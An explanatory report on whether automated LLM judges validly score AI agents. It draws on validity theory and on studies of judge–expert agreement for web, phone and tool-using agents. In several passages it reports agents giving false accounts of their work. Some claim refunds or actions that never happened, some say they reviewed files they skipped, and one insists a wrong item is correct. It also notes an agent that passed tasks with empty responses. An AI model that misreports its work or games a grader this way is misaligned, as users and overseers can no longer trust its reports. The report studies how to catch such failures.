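# Validity of automated judges as measures of AI agent performance

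## What is an automated judge, and what would make its score valid?

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools over many steps, for instance to search a database, edit files or click through a website. Developers test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. A short program can sometimes do the scoring, but often nobody has defined a correct result in a form that a program can check. Developers then commonly give the record of the agent's work to a second language model, called an automated judge or simply a judge, and ask it whether the agent succeeded. Companies use judges to compare agents before release and to monitor agents that already deal with customers. Validity concerns whether the resulting scores measure what people take them to measure, and psychologists had debated the concept for decades before AI agents existed.

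### One run, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a retail task that contains all the parts of such a test. A customer wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the customer cannot do both. The customer will choose whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The agent has the policy document and a set of tools, including one that files a return given an order number, the items and a payment method.

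A run is one attempt by the agent at this task. Its trajectory is the full record, with every message, tool call and result (many papers say transcript or trace). The outcome is the state of the shop's database when the conversation ends. A grader is whatever turns the run into a score, and in τ-bench it is code. The score is 1 if the run passes two checks and 0 otherwise. First, the final database must be identical to the single correct database that the designers worked out beforehand, in which the bottle is on its way back and nothing else has changed. Second, the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts the customer asked about. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks, usually with several runs of each because the agent may act differently each time.

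Now suppose the agent closes the conversation by telling the customer that the refund is done. That message is part of the trajectory, while the refund itself is part of the outcome. The agent may have sent the message without calling the return tool, or after ignoring an error message that came back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, whose outcome is a reservation in the database, whatever the agent says at the end. False reports of success are common in practice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that reports a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Advani counted 616 whose closing message claimed a completed action. Coding agents also overstate what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and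 colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file. In four out of five of those incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed full coverage or did not mention that files had been skipped.

A grader may need to check more than the database. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can file the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which violates the policy. The run still scores 1 because the violation is visible only in the trajectory.

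### Code, models and people as graders

A rule-based grader is code that grades by fixed checks, such as unit tests, string matches or a database comparison. It is fast, cheap to run and gives the same answer every time, but it can reject a correct answer given in an unexpected form. An agent that told the customer "54 dollars and 4 cents" would fail the string check in the task above, though the amount is right. Someone also has to work out the right answer in advance, which takes a lot of labor. To make sure that each retail task had only one correct ending, Yao and colleagues ran every task more than 40 times, inspected those with low success rates and rewrote ambiguous instructions.

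A live service has no such answer key, because nobody has solved its customers' requests beforehand. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) connects this to the oracle problem, an old difficulty in software testing. A test needs some mechanism (an "oracle") to decide whether the program behaved correctly, and often none is available. Human experts can fill the gap, and their verdicts usually serve as the reference labels for checking other graders. But experts are slow and expensive, and they cannot read every conversation. Judges can grade open-ended work at a scale that experts cannot, but they cost more than code, may vary from call to call, and need checking against human verdicts before anyone should trust them.

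One evaluation can use several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, and the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria) decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The developer chooses whether a run must satisfy every grader or only reach a minimum weighted score.

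What a judge can detect depends on what its developer puts in the prompt. The prompt always includes an instruction, usually a rubric and some or all of the trajectory, and sometimes a reference answer. Im gave a judge the conversation and the log of tool calls, without the policy document or the correct answer. To keep the input short, Im cut each tool result at 600 characters and reduced any transcript over 12,000 characters to its beginning and end, so the judge might not see a mistake in the middle of a long conversation. Im also tested a version with the policy and reran some runs without the cuts. Advani varied the input more widely, giving some judges the whole trajectory, some the trajectory without the agent's closing message, and some only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge no trajectory. A program first worked out from the tool calls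 which files the agent had looked at, and the judge only had to compare that list with the agent's report. This seems a sensible division of labor, since code is good at establishing which files an agent opened but poor at deciding whether a paragraph amounts to a claim that the agent read them all.

Judges also differ in what they return. Im's judge returned pass or fail with a short rationale, Smyth and colleagues' judge chose among four categories, and Advani's judge gave a verdict with a confidence attached. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information, and using a separate judge for each criterion. Small conventions also affect the score. For example, Im called the judge twice on each run and counted a split decision as a pass. A judge consists of the model, the prompt, the input format and the rule for combining answers. Changing any of these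 can change the error rates, so it is a little misleading to ask how accurate a model is "as a judge" without specifying the rest.

### Counting a judge's errors

To measure those error rates, a developer needs a calibration set, which is a set of runs that each have both a judge's verdict and a reference label. Here is an invented calibration set of 100 runs, where we assume the reference labels are correct.

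| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 78 | 2 (false fails) | 80 |
| Run truly failed | 12 (false passes) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A false pass is a failed run that the judge graded as a success, and a false fail is the reverse. The usual measures follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (78 + 8) / 100 = 86%.
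- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes: 78 / 80 = 97.5%.
- Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that the judge fails: 8 / 20 = 40%.
- Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded: 78 / 90 = 86.7%.

The judge's 86% accuracy is only six points higher than the 80% it would score by passing every run without reading anything, because 80 of the runs succeeded. It catches only 40% of the failures, which are usually what a developer is looking for. That 40% is uncertain because it rests on 20 runs, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The better the agent, the fewer failures a random sample of its runs contains, so people have to label more runs to estimate specificity precisely.

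Cohen's kappa is an attempt to give no credit for lucky agreement. *Beyond kappa* sets out the calculation. Take the pass rates of the two raters, here 90% for the judge and 80% for the reference labels, and ask how often they would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Both would pass a run 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, so chance alone produces 74% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

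κ = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of exactly 0. A popular scale labels anything above 0.41 "moderate" agreement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) objects that this scale comes from behavioral science with human raters and has no special authority for AI evaluation. A judge that misses 12 of 20 failures can still be rated "moderate", which illustrates the objection. Caban also notes that Cohen's kappa fits only when the same two raters score every item. Comparing one judge with one settled set of labels meets that condition, but a panel whose members change from run to run needs a different statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

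Accuracy and precision depend heavily on the agent being graded, as well as on the judge. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, while precision (which doctors call positive predictive value) changes with how common the condition is. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades a weaker agent that truly succeeds in 40 runs out of 100. It passes 39 of the 40 successes and 36 of the 60 failures, so its accuracy drops to 63% and its precision to 52%. The judge also understates the gap between the two agents, reporting success rates of 90% and 75% when the true rates are 80% and 40%. These calculations assume that the judge's error rates carry over from one agent to the other, which someone would have to check.

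In this report, "positive" means success, but other papers may define it differently. Advani scores judges on how well they detect false claims of success, so a correct detection in that paper is a correct fail verdict in this report, and sensitivity and specificity are swapped.

The word "calibration" also has two meanings. When Anthropic advises developers to calibrate judges with human experts, it means comparing the judge's verdicts with the experts', which is the sense used here. In forecasting, calibration is a property of stated probabilities: about 90% of the verdicts a judge gives with 90% confidence should be right. If the judge in the table had attached 86% confidence to every verdict, it would have been perfectly calibrated in the forecasting sense on those 100 runs, but it would still have passed 12 of the 20 failures.

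### A steady judge can still be wrong

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable, so consistency is a weak test of a judge's quality. Im's judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2%.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The paper proposes measuring invariance, the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should make no difference, and construct sensitivity, the probability that the verdict changes after a small edit that alters the correct answer. In the refund example, rewording the agent's goodbye should not change the verdict, but deleting the successful return from the tool log and the database,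 with every message left in place, should reverse it.

High invariance does not guarantee high sensitivity, or vice versa. A judge that never changes its verdict has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the opposite profile. A simple average would give both of these useless judges the same score as a mediocre one. Across seven judges, Chen and colleagues found an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of only 0.319. Those judges were deciding whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, so the figures should not be applied to agent runs. The design, which measures both properties, does carry over, because most tests of judges measure only invariance, by checking whether the verdict stays the same when length, order or formatting changes.

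### Construct validity

So far, "truly succeeded" has meant a plain fact, such as whether a refund appears in a table. But developers rarely care about one refund. They want to know whether the agent is competent at customer service, which no database records. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls this kind of attribute a construct, meaning a postulated attribute that people assume shows up in test performance. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users say it measures.

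Cronbach and Meehl set construct validation beside three more familiar kinds. Comparing a judge with expert labels on the same runs is concurrent validation. Checking whether this month's score predicts next month's complaints is predictive validation, and checking whether the test tasks are a fair sample of the work is content validation. Construct validation becomes necessary when no available criterion is good enough to define the quality being measured. The criterion may be no better than the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings of that trait as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid, and seeing him straighten a desk blotter tipped the rating. Straightening blotters is not obviously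 a better sample of rigidity than counting dots. Similarly, an expert who labels an agent's run after skimming its optimistic last message has the same weakness as the judge under test, so high agreement between them would be poor evidence that either is right.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that validity applies to the interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one interpretation and invalid for another. Scores on a suite of refund tasks might support the claim that an agent files returns correctly but give little evidence that it can run a support desk. Messick names two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a support suite does if no customer in it asks for something the policy forbids. Scores can also depend on features irrelevant to the construct. These can make the test too hard, like the string check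 that rejects "54 dollars and 4 cents", or too easy, as when a confident closing message is enough to get a pass from the judge.

A stronger model does not necessarily help, because the fault may lie in the question put to the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study meant to count the falsehoods asserted by agents working together. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the problem when scored in the original way. Such reports were more common in some experimental conditions than in others, so counting them biased the study's comparison rather than just adding noise.

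*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a valid agent test. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability, or when the task is impossible even for an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails when the grader gives a false pass to an agent that didn't do the task, or a false fail to one that did.

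A case from Zhu and colleagues shows how these conditions differ. Some airline tasks in τ-bench ask for changes that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. The database comparison was accurate, but an unchanged database did not show that the agent understood the airline's rules.

Task validity is too strict, if read literally, for agents whose behavior varies between runs. An agent that succeeds on a task in 75% of runs has some of the ability but still fails a quarter of the time. Anthropic points out that such an agent would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The condition therefore makes more sense as a claim about success rates over many runs. How high a rate should count as "having the ability" depends on the job.

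### From a verdict to a useful product

In educational testing, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. The evaluator states each inference between the test response and the intended use of the score, then asks how plausible each one is. *Validation of educational assessments* describes the stages for medical training, which go from a performance to a score, from single scores to an overall result, from that result to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. For an agent scored by an automated judge, the argument has four inferences.

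1. **Judge verdict.** The judge passed the run, and would do so again on a second reading. This link fails if the verdict changes from call to call.
2. **Task success.** The correct refund is in the database and the agent kept to the policy on the way. A steady judge can get this wrong every time.
3. **Ability.** The agent can handle returns in general, including ones that are not in the test. A shortcut in the task breaks this link even when every verdict is correct. People who read a mathematics benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes, want to know whether the system can do mathematics and not how it did on those particular problems.
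4. **Usefulness to the user.** Real customers get their problems solved. An agent may be very able at returns in a shop whose customers mostly call about late deliveries.

Outcome validity covers the step from the judge's verdict to the agent's success, and task validity covers the step from success to ability. Neither covers the last step, where an error can also make the agent look worse than it is. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

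The links can fail separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. It is harder to say how the failures combine. Caban proposes multiplying the share of validity that remains at each link. If a test loses 30% of its validity in the design of the tasks, 20% in the simulated users and 25% in the judging, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that the losses are independent and that validity can be measured on a common scale, which nobody has. Errors can also offset one another. A judge that makes ten false passes and ten false fails in 100 runs reports the right success rate, but its list of failed runs includes ten that succeeded and omits ten that failed.

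## How closely do automated judges match expert verdicts on agent runs?

Researchers can directly test how well a judge's verdicts reflect task success by comparing them with human labels on the same runs. In tests published since 2025, good judges match human labels on roughly 85 to 94% of verdicts, while two people labelling the same work match each other on about 88 to 96%. These figures are only a rough guide to how judges compare with people, because the tests count different things as a verdict and draw on samples with very different success rates. Two judges with the same overall agreement can also make opposite errors.

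### Rules and judges on web tasks

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, ran four agents, based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The tasks range from posting on a forum to updating schedules in office software. This produced 1,302 trajectories. Six experts, all web agent researchers, reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning from each run. They judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second expert also labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on one benchmark, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

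Lù and colleagues then graded the 1,106 runs in their test set with 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. The table gives the results for the rule-based graders and four of the judges on whether the runs succeeded.

| Grader | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
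| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The rule-based checks are usually right when they pass a run, but they reject 44% of the runs that experts consider successful. For example, an agent that names the right national park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park". The judges correctly pass most of these rejected runs, but they also pass more runs that failed. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed had failed according to the experts.

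The quality of the rules varies a lot between benchmarks. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, the rules had 100% precision and 91.9% recall, better than any judge. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they passed only one of the eight successful runs. This variation matters for older claims about judges, some of which used rules as the reference labels. According to Lù and colleagues, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported 80.6% accuracy for their best judge against the rules of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. Those rules reject 46% of the WebArena runs that experts pass, so a judge that agreed perfectly with experts would have scored below 100%. The same caution applies to Im's low agreement figure, which also used a benchmark's own scoring as the reference.

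### What the errors do to a leaderboard

A leaderboard shows success rates, and precision and recall determine how far these are off. A grader passes a share of the true successes equal to its recall, and those runs make up a share of all its passes equal to its precision. It follows that

reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

The success rate measured by the rules is about two thirds of the true rate (55.9 / 83.8 ≈ 0.67), and the rate measured by the GPT-4o judge is about a fifth too high (83.1 / 69.8 ≈ 1.19).

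If the factor were the same for every agent, the ranking would survive. It isn't, as the success rates on WebArena show:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

On this benchmark, experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the judge both put it behind. The rules reverse the order because their false fails lower GPT-4o's score by 17 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only four. The judge reverses it because its false passes raise Qwen2.5-VL's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by eight. Lù and colleagues emphasize the reversal by the rules, but not the one by their judge. Across all five benchmarks, the judge matches the experts' order but shrinks GPT-4o's lead from 9.0 points to 3.6, while the rules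 still put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

False passes favor agents that fail convincingly. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened an item from the first row and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. It might well have failed an agent that made the same mistake but expressed doubt about it.

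### Side effects

An agent can buy several wrong products before buying the right one, and a success label will not show the wrong purchases. Judges were very poor at flagging this kind of problem. Among the judges that assessed it, precision ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%. The GPT-4o judge flagged 91.7% of the runs that experts had flagged, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct.

The published recall figures imply that experts flagged about 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, so a judge that flagged every run would have had a precision of 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge came fairly close to doing that, flagging more than three quarters of all runs by the same arithmetic.

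The wording of the question may partly explain the disagreement. It covers unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects", which describes almost any stray click. The experts answered the same question but evidently read it more narrowly. On repetition, which is easier to define and to spot in a list of actions, the same judge had 80.4% precision and 96.9% recall.

### Newer judges and a different mix of runs

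The judges in AgentRewardBench use models from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) reports a similar test with mostly late-2025 judge models and agents that operate Android phones. The test used 931 runs on 289 tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. The study tested 30 judges by combining six judge designs with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots, which had 87.6% precision and 96.3% recall.

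The rise in precision from 70% for the GPT-4o judge on web runs to 88% for Gemini 3 Flash on phone runs could be due entirely to the higher share of successes among the phone runs. Experts passed about 27% of the web runs and 53% of the phone runs. For every 100 web runs, the GPT-4o judge passed about 22 of the 27 successes. Its precision was 69.8%, so it must have passed about 32 runs altogether, including just under 10 of the 73 failures. Its specificity was therefore about 87%. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Flash on the phone runs gives about 85%. If the GPT-4o judge had kept its error rates on a sample with 53% successes, its precision would also have been about 88%.

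Recall did rise, from 83% to 96%. On these figures, the newer judge was better at recognizing success but no better at catching failure. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two models, but it is a good reason to check specificity before trusting high precision.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five existing judge designs got wrong. When the judges used GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were false fails, often because the judges focused on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. When they used Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false passes, and the judges tended to accept half-finished work or overlook a condition in the request, such as the word "nearest". Switching the judges from one model to the other would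 therefore change all the agents' scores even if the agents performed the same.

The researchers also tested which measure of judge quality correlates with accurate rankings of agents. They computed success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, once from human labels and once from each judge. The best judge reproduced the human ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, while errors by weaker judges moved agents by up to 13 places. A judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it ranked agents. Precision alone had no relation to ranking quality, which makes sense because a judge can achieve high precision by failing every run that isn't a clear success. Judge quality and ranking quality were measured on the same 931 runs, which is a limitation.

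Precision may matter more when developers use verdicts to train agents, because every false pass rewards a failure. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a small phone agent four times, each time with rewards from a different grader. The agent trained on rule-based rewards did best, succeeding on 54.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% to 45.4% for the agents trained on judges' verdicts. Of two judges with equal accuracy, the one with higher precision produced a slightly better agent, but the difference disappeared at the final checkpoint on the full task set. These rules check the state of the phone and matched human labels 94.6% of the time, so the poor recall of the web benchmarks' rules does not mean that rule-based grading is unreliable in general.

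### What the judge gets to see

Judges differ in accuracy partly because their prompts include different evidence. The simple GPT-5-mini judge was 83.8% accurate on the phone runs with only the final screenshot and 90.8% accurate with up to 48 screenshots. The same change raised accuracy by about 5.5 points each for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about two points for GLM-4.6V. The final screenshot doesn't show a success that the agent reached partway through the run and then moved on from.

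Giving a judge more input or a more elaborate procedure does not always help. When Wang, Gu and colleagues replaced 48 small screenshots with 192 even smaller ones, accuracy fell to 86.7%. Adding a text description of the buttons and fields on screen made almost no difference for one of the two models they tested. Lù and colleagues found that a GPT-4o mini judge was slightly less precise with a screenshot and a text description of the page than with the screenshot alone. One judge design that sends the model every screenshot with action markers and detailed guidelines used six times as many tokens as the simple prompt and was no more accurate.

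### Hard tool-calling tasks without an answer key

A correct answer to compare against would seem to be the most valuable evidence a judge can have. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without one. It used 3,808 generated office workflows, each with a known correct sequence of tool calls and a request phrased in easy, medium and hard versions. The hard versions are vaguer but have the same correct answer. Five models responded with sequences of tool calls that nobody executed, so these are plans rather than full agent runs. Six judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects: choice of tools, arguments, order, and coverage of the request.

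The reported "alignment" compares the judge with a program, not an expert. The program scores the same four aspects against the known answer, and alignment is 100% minus the average gap between its score and the judge's. This is a looser measure than the share of correct verdicts.

Alignment fell as requests got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges didn't have the answer key. On hard requests without the key, Verma and colleagues report that all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of size, and call this a structural ceiling. Their detailed results range more widely, from 69% to 85%, but depend much more on which model wrote the plan than on which model judged it. Averaged over the five planning models, the best and worst judges are less than two points apart. Alignment was about 71% on plans by the weakest planning model and 84% on plans by the model for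 which judges and experts agreed most.

A simple explanation for much of this pattern is that judges without a key rarely deduct points from the full marks their prompt told them to start with. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the average score the plans deserved, so it would look accurate on good plans and inaccurate on bad ones. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planners and by at most one point for the other three. They conclude that difficulty is the main cause for capable planners and that the prompt matters for weak ones. Either way, the 77 to 82% range is a poor guide to how many bad plans a judge would catch.

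The answer key improved the alignment of some judges but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, apparently because they marked down workable plans that took the steps in a different order. The program has a similar weakness, since it penalizes harmless extras in arguments. People checked 120 of the hard cases, one person per case, and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments. The judge that matched the program best ranked fourth in agreement with these people.

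### Judges that inspect the result

A judge that only reads the record of a run can't check anything the record leaves out. An alternative is to make the judge an agent with tools to open the files, query the database or visit the web pages in question. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., 2024) introduced this idea. On 55 software development tasks, its judge agreed with human evaluators about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a non-agent judge.

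That is a large difference, but it comes from a small set of coding tasks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the approach in *AJ-Bench* on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office documents, with 516 labelled runs. For the file, database and document tasks, they replayed each run to its end so that the judge could examine the final state directly. The labels came from people, test scripts that people then checked, and, for one group of search tasks, a majority vote of six language models.

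Tools raised the average F1 score of a GPT-5-mini judge from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of a DeepSeek-V3.2 judge from 64.5 to 77.3. Without tools, both scored lower than a judge that passes every run, which has an F1 of about 67 when half the runs are successes, as was roughly the case in most parts of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, below DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools but above GPT-5-mini with tools.

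The largest gains were in office documents, where a judge can learn little about how the finished file looks from a list of clicks. With tools, GPT-5-mini wrongly passed 9% of failed spreadsheet runs, down from 37%. Elsewhere the improvement was much smaller. Even with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 49% of the failed file tasks and 57% of the failed database tasks.

Most of the remaining errors came after the judge had obtained the evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge found that one copy of each pair was still in its original place and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but then called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and passed the run. Tools can also make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools, and GPT-5-mini did worse than a plain judge on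 one group of search tasks when Shi and colleagues replaced the software around it.

### Many small verdicts or one large one

Some benchmarks split a task into parts and ask the judge about each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, did this for agents that operate Linux computers. Their 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. Annotators labelled every step of the runs, and a reviewer labelled them independently before the two compared notes. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, agreed with the human labels on whether the agent completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases. The independent reviewers agreed in 95.6%. (The paper also reports kappas between 0.85 and 0.99, but these describe agreement between two people.)

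This 94.1% agreement is the highest in any of these studies, and the judge is also the newest. But the figure is for individual subgoals, while the leaderboard reports the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. If errors on nine subgoals were independent, the judge would get all nine right in only 58% of tasks. Errors on linked subgoals surely cluster, so the real figure should be higher, but it is unlikely to be as high as 94%. Most of the leading models on the leaderboard are within about three points of one another, so the judge's errors could easily change their order.

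The judge was also weaker on questions that call for more interpretation. It scored 74.7 on whether a step made progress toward its subgoal, compared with 94.1 for people, and 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible, compared with 91.6. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible and the judge marked only 5.1%, which suggests that it tends to rate subgoals as feasible by default.

With rubrics too, the same judge will look more accurate when validated on single criteria than on whole tasks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests whether phone agents can fill in details that a user left out, such as which restaurant is "my usual". A judge with access to a user profile that the agent never sees checks about five criteria per task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of the criteria that an agent had met, and its errors were independent, it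 would fail 14% of the fully successful runs on tasks with five criteria.

### Researchers who check their own judge

Many published figures come from researchers validating a judge they built for their own benchmark. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to grade iPhone agents on 133 tasks. The judge read each full trajectory and returned a single pass or fail. It matched human verdicts on 89% of 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77. With that sample size, the 95% interval for the match rate is about 82% to 93%. All 128 runs came from Claude Opus 4.6, but the benchmark uses the judge to compare six models, including GPT-5.4 Mini itself.

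Such a check is legitimate and much better than none, but researchers can adjust a prompt until it does well on their sample, and they have little reason to publish a judge that does badly. Tests by outsiders can show lower accuracy. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested judges from existing phone benchmarks and found that two designs from the A3 benchmark reached only 76 to 84% accuracy, depending on the model. To estimate how much a judge's advantage shrinks on new tasks, they picked the best of their 30 judges on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth. It ranked between first and ninth there and was on average 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the best judge for that benchmark.

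The table sets the main results side by side. The percentages measure different things, so a higher number does not mean a better judge.

| Study | Sample | Judge models | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 web runs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | Precision 53–70%, recall 72–90% | Experts |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 931 phone runs | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and others | Accuracy 76–91% | Two to four graduate students per run |
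| Verma and colleagues | 3,808 workflows | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Alignment 69–85% on hard requests without a key | A program |
| Shi and colleagues | 516 runs | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | F1 of 72 and 77 | People, checked scripts, some model votes |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 iPhone runs | GPT-5.4 Mini | Accuracy 89%, kappa 0.77 | Human annotators |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 2,814 subgoals in 305 tasks | GPT-5.6-Sol | Agreement 94% on subgoals | Annotators with a reviewer |

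Only the last row uses a judge from the GPT-5.6 generation, and that study gives some idea of how much a stronger model improves agreement on identical runs. At the highest reasoning setting, agreement on subgoals was 91.2% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model and 94.1% for the largest, at 16 times the cost. Reasoning made more difference than size, since the largest model reached only 83.8% with reasoning switched off. Verma and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning changed their judge's alignment by no more than 0.3 points. Their judge had a handful of tool calls to check, while the OSWorld-Pro judge had to follow runs with up to hundreds of screenshots, so reasoning may help mainly on long records. The table's most widely applicable warning, that three in ten passes are false, comes from its oldest judges and from a sample in which only about one run in four succeeded.

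## What should a judge be checked against when experts disagree?

The comparisons above treat human labels as correct, but agreement with those labels is evidence that a judge is valid only if they really are correct. When labellers overlook a policy violation, a judge loses credit for flagging it and gains credit for missing it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on trajectories in which experts had marked the errors. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms were real errors that the experts had missed, so the judges' true precision is probably higher than the published 37 to 88%.

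The natural baseline for a judge's agreement with experts is how often the experts agree with each other. When two experts reach different verdicts on the same run, no judge can match both.

### How often experts agree about agent work

In the studies above, two people labelling the same work usually agreed on about nine verdicts in ten, and most of those verdicts were about whether an agent had finished a concrete task. People agree less when the question calls for more judgment. Jia and colleagues had people score 117 trajectories on six aspects, including plan quality and efficiency. They report a human consensus rate of 70% on the development half and 67% on the test half. Cohen's kappa between judge and human scores on the test half ranged from 0.50 for plan quality to 0.86 for tool selection.

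These figures don't show that the judges did as well as people, because a consensus rate and a kappa are different quantities. The paper also describes the labelling in two ways, once as one annotator scoring each trajectory and another verifying the scores, and once as three annotators grading all the trajectories. The difference matters because a verifier who sees the first annotator's score is likely to accept it, which makes agreement look higher than it would between independent graders.

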